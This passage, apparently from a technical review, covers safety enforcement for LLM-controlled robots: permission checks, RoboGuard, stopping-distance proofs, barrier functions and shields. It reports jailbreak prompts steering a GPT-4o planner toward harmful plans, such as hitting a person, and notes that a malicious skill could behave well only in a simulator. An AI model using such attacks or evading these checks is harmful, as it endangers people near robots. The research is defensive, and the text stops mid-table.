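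The supervisor first runs a preflight check. It compares what the skill needs with what the robot offers, including sensors, command format and control frequency, and lists the operations the session may use. If the skill and robot are incompatible, it rejects the session before the skill can access the robot. During execution, components called action bridges convert the skill's output into the robot's units and coordinates.

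The next component, SafetyGuard, checks every action or chunk after this conversion and before transmission. It rejects malformed numbers, tests the command against limits on joint angles, workspace, speed, acceleration, duration and frequency, and takes the state of the emergency stop into account. A check before the conversion would miss errors that the conversion introduces. For example, if a skill works in millimetres and the arm in metres, a faulty conversion can make a harmless value a thousand times too large. When a command breaks a limit, SafetyGuard refuses it, replaces it with a safe halt or trims it in a way the configuration explicitly permits.

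Two more barriers deal with failures that inspecting commands cannot detect. The supervisor monitors regular heartbeat signals from the other components and ends the session when they stop, so that an old chunk does not keep running after its sender has failed. The robot's own joint limits, collision detection and emergency stop remain active even if everything above them fails, and Liu and colleagues treat these as the final authority.

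SafetyGuard checks the commands a skill sends after the skill call is approved, which a check on skill calls does not cover. The limits that Liu and colleagues list for it describe the robot and its workspace, and none refers to where people are. It would hold the kitchen arm to a fixed maximum speed, but would need information about people's positions to slow the arm near them.

The shared files make each handover easy to inspect, but an attacker could also tamper with them. A program that can write to the session file can submit orders, and the safety limits are in another file. Liu and colleagues require that the system's learning process leave the safety constraints unchanged, but on an actual robot, file permissions or something stronger would have to enforce this. The supervisor also reads the session file only at intervals, which delays its response. Liu and colleagues name faster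 notification as future work, because a robot may need to react to a safety violation within milliseconds.

The hardware evidence for this design is thin. Liu and colleagues describe three tests, but give no result figures for any of them: they submit incompatible configurations to the supervisor, send over-limit chunks to SafetyGuard, and time the emergency stop. They call a Franka arm the primary platform for manipulation, but their table of supported hardware marks the Franka arms as untested. All three tests use the intended path rather than trying to reach the motors another way, so even perfect scores would not establish complete mediation.

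### Certified safety functions in hardware

Manufacturers of industrial robots build safety functions, such as the emergency stop, a stop when somebody opens a gate and a monitored speed limit, into a separate safety controller, so that protecting people does not depend on the ordinary control software. Such a controller commonly has two channels that process the same signals, and it stops the robot if they disagree. One function, safe torque off, removes the power that lets the motors produce force, whatever commands the software sends. Here the wiring provides complete mediation, because no message from a skill module can restore the power.

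Engineers rate safety functions by performance level, from a to e, under the standard ISO 13849-1. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. An enforcement layer that runs as an ordinary program under Linux normally has no such rating. To get one, its developers would have to show how often it fails dangerously, including when the operating system fails.

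ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO revised it in 2025. It requires manufacturers and integrators to provide specified safety functions and to show that each one is reliable enough. The revision makes explicit the functional-safety requirements that the 2011 edition often only implied, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work alongside people, and adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. A factory that connects a language model to a robot arm still needs the safety functions, and they have to work regardless of what the model proposes. The kitchen robot is outside the scope of ISO 10218 and closer to that of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots.

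The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and also covers household robots, comes close to the reference monitor's condition on tampering. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interventions in that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. If a machine's behaviour evolves through learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. An independent body must assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

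A certified function could enforce part of the kitchen robot's speed rule. The rule's limit of a quarter of a metre per second is also the limit that ISO 10218 sets for manual operation at reduced speed, and safety controllers routinely monitor it. However, the owner's rule applies only when a person is within a metre, so the safety controller would need a sensor with a matching safety rating to detect people. Laser scanners with such ratings exist for factory floors, but they typically scan a single plane near the ground and could miss a hand reaching across the counter. The hardware could impose the low speed all the time if the owner accepts a slow robot. Otherwise, the hardware can guarantee only a higher overall maximum, and the software layer must slow the robot near people.

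## Checking permissions and written rules

An enforcement layer that receives every command still needs rules for which ones to accept. The simplest are permission rules, which the layer can apply using only names and labels, without predicting how the robot will move.

### One request, from skill name to decision

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot installs a third skill module, for preparing food, that includes the skill "use the knife". Somebody asks for sliced bread, and the agent calls that skill.

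The layer first looks up the skill in a registry of installed modules. In AEROS, the agent can see a skill only while its module is active, and the owner can deactivate a module without removing it. The lookup also catches calls to skills that don't exist, which a language model can make by inventing a plausible name.

Next, the layer reads the manifest. In AEROS, by Qin and colleagues, each module declares the sensors, actuators, communication channels and computing resources it uses. The food module might list the arm, the gripper, the wrist camera and the knife, and rate "use the knife" as high risk. The knife is listed as an actuator, as in the AEROS tests, so that a rule can block it by name.

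The layer then runs three checks. The first is the operator's override, which lets the owner ban the knife regardless of the other settings. The second compares the request with the module's declared permissions, so the layer would refuse if the food module tried to use the wheels. The third compares the skill's risk level and the actuators it needs with the limits in force. A module can therefore do only what its declared permissions and the runtime's rules both allow.

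The layer then allows, modifies, refuses or escalates the request, although AEROS itself has no escalation step.

Whether a request should be allowed depends on where the robot is. *Governed Capability Evolution* defines three sets of rules, called profiles, for different environments. The simulation profile is permissive, the profile for real robots is stricter, and the profile for spaces shared with people requires approval for high-risk actions. The paper uses these profiles to judge new versions of skill modules, but the same idea works for single requests. The table shows how "use the knife" might be handled under rules that the kitchen robot's owner could choose.

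| Step | Simulation | Empty room | Room with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill registered and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner's override | None | None | Knife only with approval |
| Manifest covers arm, gripper and knife | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit for high-risk skills | None | Reduced speed | Approval needed |
| Result | Allow | Modify: run at reduced speed | Escalate to the owner |

If the owner does not answer, the layer should treat the silence as a refusal.

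The outcome of a permission check depends on which profile the layer applies. If the agent chose the profile, a mistaken or manipulated agent could choose "simulation" while the robot stood next to a child. A switch that only the owner can operate prevents this, but the owner may forget to change it when guests arrive. A sensor that detects people is more convenient, but its errors can make the layer apply the wrong profile. A cautious designer would make the strictest profile the default and switch to a looser one only on good evidence that the room is empty.

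### The AEROS permission experiment

Qin and colleagues tested the AEROS rule engine with valid and invalid requests. They ran 100 trials with 18 types of request in each, for a total of 1,800 checks. Some invalid requests were for a blocked actuator, such as a knife, or for a high-risk skill. Others were for a skill that did not exist or that belonged to a different module, such as a dumpling skill while the robot was working under the table-cleaning module.

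The rule engine blocked every invalid request and no valid ones. All the invalid requests went through when it was switched off. Each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so the runtime can check every skill call without noticeable delay.

Qin and colleagues call this result deterministic by construction. The engine contains no randomness or learned component, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, and the perfect score follows from how they defined the rules. The hundred repetitions therefore add little to the 18 basic tests. The experiment does verify that the code implements the rules correctly, which is useful because a programmer can easily put two checks in the wrong order. Qin and colleagues note that a learned filter would instead need a test that measures how often it makes each type of error.

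None of the invalid requests that Qin and colleagues list tested a physical limit, such as excessive speed or a target outside the workspace, although they include motion limits among the rules that the runtime checks before it forwards an action. The engine could decide all of these requests from a name, a label or the active module. The perfect score therefore does not show whether the layer would stop a permitted skill from swinging the knife too fast.

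The test was also small, with two modules, 12 skills and 6 rules. Qin and colleagues have not tested the system with fifty or more modules. At that size, the main difficulty may be writing the additional rules rather than speed, because the people who write them can make mistakes or contradict each other.

### Manifests that misstate the skill

All these checks rely on the manifest, which the supplier writes. When someone installs an AEROS module, the toolchain verifies that the package is complete, its dependencies are consistent and its interfaces are correct. It does not inspect the skill's internal logic, so a supplier could label a skill "wipe the counter, low risk" even though it swings the arm at head height, and the package would still pass.

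How much harm a false manifest can do depends on which part is false. If the supplier leaves the wheels out of the manifest and the skill then tries to drive, the layer blocks the command, provided it also checks commands below the skill call, and only the supplier's own skill fails. A false risk level is more dangerous because the layer has nothing to compare it with. A digital signature would not expose the false level, since it only proves who wrote the manifest.

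Honest suppliers also get labels wrong. *Governed Capability Evolution* cites research on software libraries that found breaking changes in about a third of releases, despite version labels meant to signal them.

One remedy is to base a skill's risk level on the equipment it uses, so that any skill involving the knife counts as high risk whatever the supplier wrote. Another is to run the skill in a simulator before installation and compare its behaviour with its description. This can expose a careless supplier, but a malicious one could write a skill that recognises the simulator and behaves well there. The owner would still need limits on the robot's motion that apply whatever the manifest contains.

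### The confused deputy

A correct manifest does not prevent a permitted skill from acting for somebody who lacks the permission. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and named it the *confused deputy*. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output to the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permissions.

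Suppose the kitchen robot's food module may use the knife but its cleaning module may not. To open a sealed packet of cloths, the cleaning module sends the food module a request to use the knife. If the layer checks only whether the food module may use the knife, it approves the request. The AEROS experiment included a similar case, in which the dumpling skill was called under the cleaning module. The engine blocked the call because its rules cover the context as well as the skill.

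This protection works only if the layer has the right context, which is harder to establish when the agent is a language model. In AEROS, the agent can call the skills of every active module, so it has their combined permissions. The cleaning module could therefore use the knife skill indirectly. If it reported "packet sealed, cut it open", the agent might call the skill as an ordinary food task. A sentence from a child at the table could have the same effect.

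The layer can require both the requester and the skill that does the work to have permission for an action. If their permission sets are P(requester) and P(skill), the layer allows only actions in P(requester) ∩ P(skill). A capability system like seL4's gets a similar result with unforgeable tokens that grant access. The cleaning module would have to pass along its own token for the knife, but it doesn't have one.

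Both methods need to identify the requester, but a language model's plan may combine the owner's request, a module's report and a label in a camera image. The layer could give the plan only the permissions of the least trusted source that contributed to it. That solves this problem, but it would stop the robot from slicing bread whenever the cleaning module had recently sent the agent a message. Since few household tasks need a knife, asking the owner each time the robot needs one is probably better.

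### When an update changes the skill

A skill may change in an update after the owner has approved it. *Governed Capability Evolution* gives the example of a grasping skill whose new version succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and no longer checks alignment before grasping. The force stays under the hard limit, so every grasp passes a check on individual actions. Yet the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for undoing a failed update had relied on the alignment check.

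The paper therefore treats each new version as a candidate and puts it through four compatibility checks:

- The *interface* check tests whether the agent and the runtime can still call the skill, given any changes to its inputs, outputs and dependencies.
- The *policy* check looks for additional permissions and for behaviour that the existing rules do not cover.
- The *behavioural* check runs the candidate and compares its success, timing, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries with those of the old version.
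- The *recovery* check covers the fallback and safe aborts, and also whether the system can still recognise a failure and return to the old version.

The interface and policy checks rely largely on the manifest, so they can give the wrong result if the manifest is false. The behavioural check is harder to evade because it uses records of what the skill did. However, it needs an earlier version for comparison, and a newly installed module has none.

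Candidates that pass go through simulator tests and then *shadow deployment*, in which the new version receives the same inputs as the active one but controls nothing. It can take over only after that, and the system keeps monitoring it and can restore the old version.

In one experiment, the four checks screened 18 harmless candidates and 24 with deliberate faults. They accepted all the harmless ones and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The other six lay just inside the thresholds. One type raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, below the check's threshold of 0.05. According to the paper, later stages caught these six. Shadow deployment caught 40% of the regressions found before activation, and problems with excessive retries appeared only there. When the researchers disturbed versions that were already active, about 80% of attempts to restore the previous version succeeded.

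The staged process blocked unsafe versions, but it also prevented most of the improvement. A robot that received no updates completed 65.5% of its tasks. Direct replacement raised this by about seven percentage points. The staged process raised it by about two, which is less than the variation between runs. Rule violations were about the same with the staged process (9.4%) as with no updates (10.2%), but rose to 28.2% with direct replacement. On these figures, the owner of the kitchen robot could refuse all updates and lose little, unless an update fixed a safety fault.

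The researchers built the faults to match the four checks, so the detection rates may be lower for faults that nobody anticipated, as the paper acknowledges. The simulator also restores a previous state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding a pan of hot soup when the old version takes over.

### Rules that depend on the scene

Permission rules work well for equipment that a rule can name. Whether an action breaks a general rule such as "do not harm anyone" depends on what is around the robot, as it does with collision avoidance. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "move forward", which is dangerous near a cliff. Some systems put general rules in the planning model's prompt and rely on that model to follow them.

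*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) proposes an external check called RoboGuard. A separate language model translates general rules into precise constraints for the current scene, and a conventional program then checks the robot's plan against those constraints.

The separate model receives the designer's rules, a description of the commands the robot can carry out, and a map. The map is a graph of places the robot can reach, with objects and people attached to them. The model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot prompt it directly. For this reason, Ravichandran and colleagues call it the root of trust.

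It writes the constraints in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". If the map shows a person at the table, the model might write

G ¬goto(table),

which forbids the robot to drive to the table at any point in the plan. A rule against blocking doorways needs a constraint with two parts:

G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)).

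This allows the robot to enter the doorway as long as it later moves on. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and", so a plan has to satisfy every one.

The second stage turns the combined constraint into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The program feeds the planned actions into the automaton in order, and the plan passes if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as a synthesis step that follows the proposed plan as far as safety allows. The algorithm they print is simpler and returns either the whole plan, if it passes, or the safety constraints. If the plan fails, the robot has to keep within the constraints but no longer has to complete the original task.

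### RoboGuard's results

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, in simulation and on a wheeled robot. They wrote 70 harmful requests covering seven kinds of behaviour, such as driving into a person or entering a dangerous area, and tried each in three types of simulated environment. The unprotected planner refused nearly all of the requests when they were made directly, but it produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases when the prompts were designed to overcome its refusals. RoboGuard reduced that rate to 2.3%.

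Those prompts were prepared without access to RoboGuard. Attackers who could see its decisions and adapt to them succeeded in 2.5% of cases, and attackers who could also see its constraints and map succeeded in 5.2%. On the physical robot, all 35 harmful prompts worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it. With so few trials, a true failure rate of up to about 8% is still consistent with this result. The simulated scenes also included harder cases than the physical tests.

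RoboGuard also let the planner complete all the safe tasks, but these involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, and none required the robot to approach a person. In the kitchen, G ¬goto(table) would stop the robot from bringing the glass to anyone sitting there. A better rule would let it approach slowly, but a constraint that mentions only destinations cannot limit speed. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

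RoboGuard can also fail to protect people if the robot's map is incomplete. In one physical trial, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and the robot began to explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint to protect them and stopped the plan. A person the sensors missed would not have had this protection.

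### When the checker is a learned model

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a safe result, meaning one that satisfies the constraints the second model wrote, whatever plan the first model proposes. If the second model overlooks a danger, the program correctly enforces an incomplete set of constraints. They traced the failures in their tests to the step where the model writes the constraints. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

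The guarantee depends on the checker, not on which planner proposes the plan, although the tests used only one planner. It is also sensitive to the checker's settings. In one set of office scenes, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases when the model reasoned step by step before writing its constraints. The rate was 12.8% without this reasoning, and 25.7% when the model's output was also made more random. Replacing or reconfiguring the checker can therefore affect safety and needs its own tests.

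A low error rate also gives less protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attack succeeds independently with a probability of 5.2%, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.052)²⁰ ≈ 0.66.

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. By contrast, a fixed rule against using the knife blocks the twentieth attempt just as it blocks the first, provided the code is correct and the request names the knife.

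In these tests, GPT-4o served as both planner and checker. Shielding the checker from the user protects it against manipulation, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same danger. The paper does not test whether a different model would miss different dangers or whether a newer one would miss fewer.

A designer can limit the damage by combining the two kinds of rule. People write and review a fixed set of constraints, φ(fixed), and the model adds constraints for the scene, φ(scene). The plan must satisfy

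φ(fixed) ∧ φ(scene).

The model must not be able to delete or reinterpret the fixed constraints. The plan then obeys them however badly the model performs. If the model omits a constraint of its own, the robot loses only the extra protection that constraint would have added. A constraint that is too strict makes the robot refuse something it could safely do.

### Who writes the rules

In RoboGuard, the system designer writes the general rules before the robot starts. Ravichandran and colleagues used three in their main tests: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. For a simulated disaster, they replaced the first two with a rule against obstructing first responders, because the robot's main purpose was to find and help victims. For a construction site, where the robot had to enter hazardous areas, they dropped the third rule and kept the other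 two.

RoboGuard also worked with the disaster rules, reducing unsafe plans from 97.5% to 2.5%. These figures measure only whether the robot followed the rules it had. Whether a rescue robot may ignore privacy is a decision about people's interests, and the victims might disagree with the designer.

In AEROS, the supplier writes the manifest, and the robot's operator sets the override and the runtime rules. The supplier knows the skill well but has a commercial reason to avoid refusals. The owner knows the kitchen and who eats there but probably cannot judge how much grip force is safe. Guests face the same risks as the owner but normally have no say.

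One solution is for the manufacturer to set limits that nobody in the household can loosen, while the owner can add restrictions, such as keeping the robot out of the bedroom. If an action needs everyone's permission, no party can remove a protection that another has set. But the restrictions add up. A manufacturer's ban on knives near people would also prevent a robot from cutting food for an owner who cannot hold a knife. Someone with the authority to grant an exception would have to do so and take responsibility for it.

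The agent should not be able to change the rules, even when it believes the owner wants it to. If the owner says "you can use the knife" while talking about today's lunch, the agent might take this as permanent permission. The owner should make rule changes directly in the enforcement layer, for example through an app that shows exactly what the new rule allows.

In a checker like RoboGuard's, a model writes part of the rules even when a designer provides them. If the designer writes "respect privacy", the model determines whether the robot must stay out of a room where somebody is sleeping. RoboGuard prompts the model to give a reason for each constraint, so the designer can review these interpretations and replace the vague rule with a more specific one.

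## Checking whether a motion is physically safe

A permission check can show that the driving module is allowed to use the wheels, but not that the robot will stop before it reaches a person. Stopping in time depends on distances, speeds and brakes, so the enforcement layer also needs a test that predicts motion.

A speed limit doesn't guarantee that a motion is safe. As an illustration, suppose the rules let the kitchen robot drive at up to 1.5 metres per second across open floor, and it is moving at 1 metre per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. If a stool stands 20 centimetres ahead, the robot is obeying its limit and has touched nothing, but it will hit the stool at nearly half a metre per second even if the enforcement layer brakes at once.

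The owner's rule, which limits the robot to a quarter of a metre per second when a person is within a metre, has the same weakness. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety devices around machines, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from Pilz, which makes such devices. In the half second that the robot takes to brake from 1 metre per second, the person covers 80 centimetres and the robot covers 25. If the layer reacts only when the person is a metre away, the robot breaks the rule for more than a third of a second, and the two meet just before it stops. To enforce the rule, the layer has to slow the robot before the person is within a metre.

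### The stopping-distance test

The layer has to check whether the robot could still brake in time to avoid a collision after carrying out a command. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) derived a test for this and proved it correct for wheeled robots. The test uses the robot's speed v, maximum acceleration A, braking strength b and distance D to the nearest obstacle. It also uses ε, the longest time that can pass before the robot can act on a new decision, including sensor, computer and motor delays.

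Take an obstacle that doesn't move. Under full braking the robot stops after v/b seconds and travels v²/(2b) on the way, so it can still avoid the obstacle as long as

D > v²/(2b).

Now a skill asks to accelerate. If the layer agrees, it may have no chance to intervene for a time ε. In the worst case the robot accelerates at A throughout, covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. It must then still have room to stop from that higher speed, which takes (v + Aε)²/(2b). Accelerating is therefore safe if

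D > vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives the form that Mitsch and colleagues use:

D > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With v = 1 m/s, A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.41 metres. If the cycle takes half a second, it is 0.25 + 0.94, or 1.19 metres. With the same robot and brakes, the slower check adds 78 centimetres to the required distance. A language model, which took more than a second per turn in the ROSClaw tests, is therefore too slow to be the last check before a command reaches the wheels.

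When the test fails, the layer brakes, which needs no further test. After t seconds of braking, the robot has moved vt − bt²/2 closer to the obstacle, and its stopping distance has shrunk by the same amount, from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b). The margin between the remaining distance and the stopping distance therefore stays the same until the robot stands still. This margin existed when braking began, because the robot either started at rest or had passed the test in the previous cycle. For fixed obstacles, this establishes the acceptance and fallback premises of the induction over control cycles.

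Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proofs hold for every value of the parameters and for both straight and curved paths, which no number of simulated runs could establish. They treat the robot as a point, so engineers account for a real robot's width by enlarging each obstacle by the robot's shape before measuring the distance.

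### People, sensor errors and wet floors

A person may keep walking towards the robot until it has stopped, which takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds from the last decision. If V is the highest speed the designer expects of anyone in the room, the required distance grows by

V(ε + (v + Aε)/b).

For the kitchen robot with ε = 0.1 s, this distance is 1.6 × 0.65 = 1.04 metres. ISO 13855 calculates its distance similarly. According to Pilz, the standard multiplies the approach speed by the total response time, including the time the machine takes to stop, then adds supplements for reach and for factors such as measurement uncertainty.

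An error in the robot's measured position adds directly to the required distance. Weak brakes increase it more. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking but not its acceleration, the designer must replace b with b/2 throughout the formula. If the speed reading is uncertain, the formula uses the highest speed consistent with it. Mitsch and colleagues prove each correction separately. The table adds them up for the kitchen robot at 1 metre per second.

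| Distance the robot needs before it may accelerate | ε = 0.1 s | ε = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle | 0.41 m | 1.19 m |
| Person approaching at 1.6 m/s | 1.45 m | 3.19 m |
| The same, with a position error of up to 5 cm | 1.50 m | 3.24 m |
| The same, with brakes at half strength | 2.68 m | 5.00 m |

A robot that needs five metres of clear floor will rarely move at this speed in an ordinary kitchen. The sensor error is the smallest item in the table, and the delay is by far the largest item that better software could reduce.

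The figure of 1.6 metres per second is an assumption, and a fairly low one for a home. The standard gives 2 metres per second for hands and arms. The catalogue entry for an earlier edition, CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, excludes running, jumping and falling, but the kitchen robot's owner may have a four-year-old who could run towards it. If somebody approaches faster than V, the proof no longer applies.

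When people are moving around the robot, the guarantee is only what Mitsch and colleagues call *passive safety*, which means that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. Even when all the assumptions hold, somebody can still walk into a stationary robot that is holding a hot pan. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger version, *passive friendly safety*, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop too. The robot must then keep an extra distance equal to how far a person moves before reacting and while stopping. For somebody who reacts in half a second and slows as quickly as the robot does, that is another 1.44 metres.

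### How much caution the test costs

These distances protect people partly by preventing the robot from moving. With ε = 0.1 s, the kitchen robot could not start moving if a person stood within 25 centimetres, and it would need 50 centimetres of clearance to travel at 0.25 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues give similar figures for a robot with equal acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.05 seconds. When the nearest obstacle is 25 centimetres away, that robot may travel at up to 0.61 metres per second if the obstacle cannot move, but only 0.12 if it might move at 1 metre per second. With a faster obstacle and a longer cycle, the speed limit can fall to zero, even for a robot with stronger brakes.

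More exact models remove the unnecessary part of this caution. The basic test assumes full acceleration, whatever the skill commands. If the layer uses the commanded acceleration instead, a robot holding its speed needs 0.35 metres to a fixed obstacle rather than 0.41. The layer can also give each obstacle its own top speed, so that it treats the counter as fixed and only people as walking. For tight curves, it can measure the distance from the obstacle to the robot's path. A robot circling on the spot may travel four metres in a second while staying within two thirds of a metre of its starting point, but the basic test would reserve all four metres.

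None of these refinements allows the robot to hand somebody a glass, because a handover brings the gripper up to the person's fingers. To allow handovers, the designer has to give up the claim that the moving robot never touches anyone, and instead limit speed and force so that a touch does no harm. A distance test can't set the force limit, because how hard the gripper may press depends on what it is pressing against, and a layer that models people as moving points does not contain that information.

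### Control barrier functions

The stopping-distance test gives a yes or a no. An arm that works among dishes would stop and start all the time under such a test, so for arms, designers often prefer a filter that corrects a command instead of refusing it. A common tool is the *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the kitchen arm, h could be the clearance between the gripper and somebody's hand. The filter requires that

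dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. The clearance may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Among all commands u that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed command, which means that it minimises ‖u − u(proposed)‖².

If α is 10 per second, the clearance is 6 centimetres and the gripper moves straight towards a resting hand at speed u, the clearance shrinks at the rate u. The condition is then u ≤ 10 × 0.06, or 0.6 metres per second. If the skill proposes 1.0 metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.6 and leaves any sideways component of the command unchanged. With the same proposed speed, the filter would leave the whole command unchanged at a clearance of 10 centimetres or more, and would reduce the speed to 0.3 metres per second at 3 centimetres.

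This simple version assumes that the arm can take on any speed at once. To follow the falling limit from 0.6 metres per second, the gripper would have to slow at 6 m/s², three times what the kitchen robot's wheels can manage. For the wheels, the designer can build the stopping distance into the function:

h = D − v²/(2b).

If the command is now an acceleration a and the robot is moving towards a fixed obstacle, the condition works out as

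a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

Far from the obstacle, this permits acceleration. At h = 0, it permits only full braking (a = −b), which is the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved safe.

The condition also has to hold at every instant, but a real layer sends commands at intervals. At 20 commands a second, the gripper in the example moves 3 centimetres before the next check and has 3 centimetres left. At 5 commands a second, it would move 12 centimetres and hit the hand, even though every command satisfied the condition when it was sent. A slower layer therefore needs a smaller α or an extra margin.

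If the hand moves towards the gripper, the gripper's speed limit falls by the hand's speed. A hand approaching at 0.5 metres per second lowers the limit to 0.1 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the limit is −0.4, so the gripper has to back away at 0.4 metres per second or more. But if a kettle stands 2 centimetres behind the gripper, the kettle's condition limits the retreat to 0.2 metres per second. No command satisfies both conditions, so the optimisation has no solution.

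A designer has to decide in advance what the arm should do when it cannot satisfy every constraint. One option is to rank the constraints, so that the arm risks hitting the kettle to avoid the hand. Another is to switch to the fallback. Either is better than discovering the conflict during operation, but neither helps if both objects are people. The filter could help prevent such conflicts, but it would have to identify the states that lead to them.

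### Shields and reachable sets

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this for systems with a finite number of states. They developed the method for programs that learn by trial and error and might try something dangerous while learning. They express the safety requirement in temporal logic, which RoboGuard also uses, and compute a *shield* that keeps the learner's decisions from violating the requirement.

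Suppose a robot on a grid can move zero, one or two squares per step and can change its speed by at most one square per step. To find the safe states, a program first marks every state in which the robot collides. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, allowing for any step a person might take. It repeats this until no new marks appear. The unmarked states are the safe set, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot in it.

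Suppose the robot is moving at two squares per step, with two free squares between it and the counter. Moving another two squares would not hit anything, but the robot would then be right against the counter and could only slow to one square per step, so its next move would be a collision. The shield therefore blocks the two-square move but still lets the robot slow to one square.

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield depends on the behaviour it observes, a simplified model of the environment and the safety requirement, but not on the details of the learning algorithm. In their experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The main drawback they name is that somebody has to supply a model of when each action is unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of work on learning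 this model, including its probabilities, from data. The quality of such a shield depends on the quality of the data, and data about small children next to moving robots are scarce.

The number of states is the other obstacle. A five-metre by five-metre kitchen divided into 5-centimetre squares has 10,000 positions. With eight directions and five speeds, the robot alone has 400,000 states. Adding one person, who can stand on any square, raises that to four billion, and adding a second raises it to forty trillion.

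*Reachability* methods compute the same kind of set for continuous motion. They use the equations of motion and assume the worst possible disturbances, including people's steps. For each state, they calculate how close the robot would come to a harmful state even with its best response. The filter leaves commands unchanged until this distance approaches zero, then applies the best avoiding action. Unlike a hand-made barrier function, the result accounts for corners such as the one between the hand and the kettle, provided both are in the model.

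The standard way to compute this set is to divide each dimension of the state into steps. With 50 steps per dimension, a state of four numbers needs about six million points, and a state of six numbers needs nearly sixteen billion. The state of a seven-joint arm has fourteen numbers, a position and a speed for each joint. That makes about 6 × 10²³ points, so nobody computes the set exactly for a whole arm.

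One way to avoid this is to look forward from the present state only. The moving-obstacle test of Mitsch and colleagues does this by requiring that the area the robot can reach before it stops does not overlap the area the person can reach in the same time. The test takes little computation, but it doesn't account for the robot's ability to swerve. Another way is to train a neural network to approximate the value, often directly from camera images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters of this kind to enforce constraints stated in words. On 50 scenes per task, robots had fewer collisions with the filters than without them. Robots whose filters received the true positions of the obstacles finished more tasks than those whose filters worked from images, with similar or fewer collisions. With the image-based filters, robots still collided often on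 two tasks, grabbing and wiping. A learned filter doesn't need a grid, but it has no proof of safety because nobody can check the network's output in every state.

| Filter | What it needs to know | Computation in advance | Computation per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance test | Distance, speed, braking strength, delay, top speed of others | None beyond the proof | One formula |
| Control barrier function | Shapes and positions, how each command changes the clearance | Finding a suitable h | A small optimisation |
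| Shield | A finite model that covers every possible move | A search through all states | A table lookup |
| Backward reachability | Equations of motion, bounds on disturbances | A grid that grows exponentially, or training a network | Evaluating a stored function |

### Filters behind vision-language-action models

A barrier function can correct a command however it was produced, so it also works on commands from a *vision-language-action model*, a learned controller driven by camera images and instructions. Two research groups have used barrier functions to filter commands from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

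*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS. A general vision-language model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and names the one obstacle it rates most critical. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras provide its surface points, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper. Before each command is sent, the filter computes the clearance between the two ellipsoids and makes the smallest correction that meets the barrier condition, with α set to 10 per second as in the example above. This takes about a third of a millisecond, roughly a fiftieth of the time the model takes to produce its output.

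Hu and colleagues ran 1,600 test episodes across 16 simulated household tasks, with an everyday object placed near the target or in the arm's path. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the design by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and by tracking the obstacle in the camera image when it moves. Agarwal also reran AEGIS from its published code, using a different model to name the obstacle. A collision means that the obstacle shifted by more than a millimetre in the simulations, or that the arm touched the obstacle in the physical tests.

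| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
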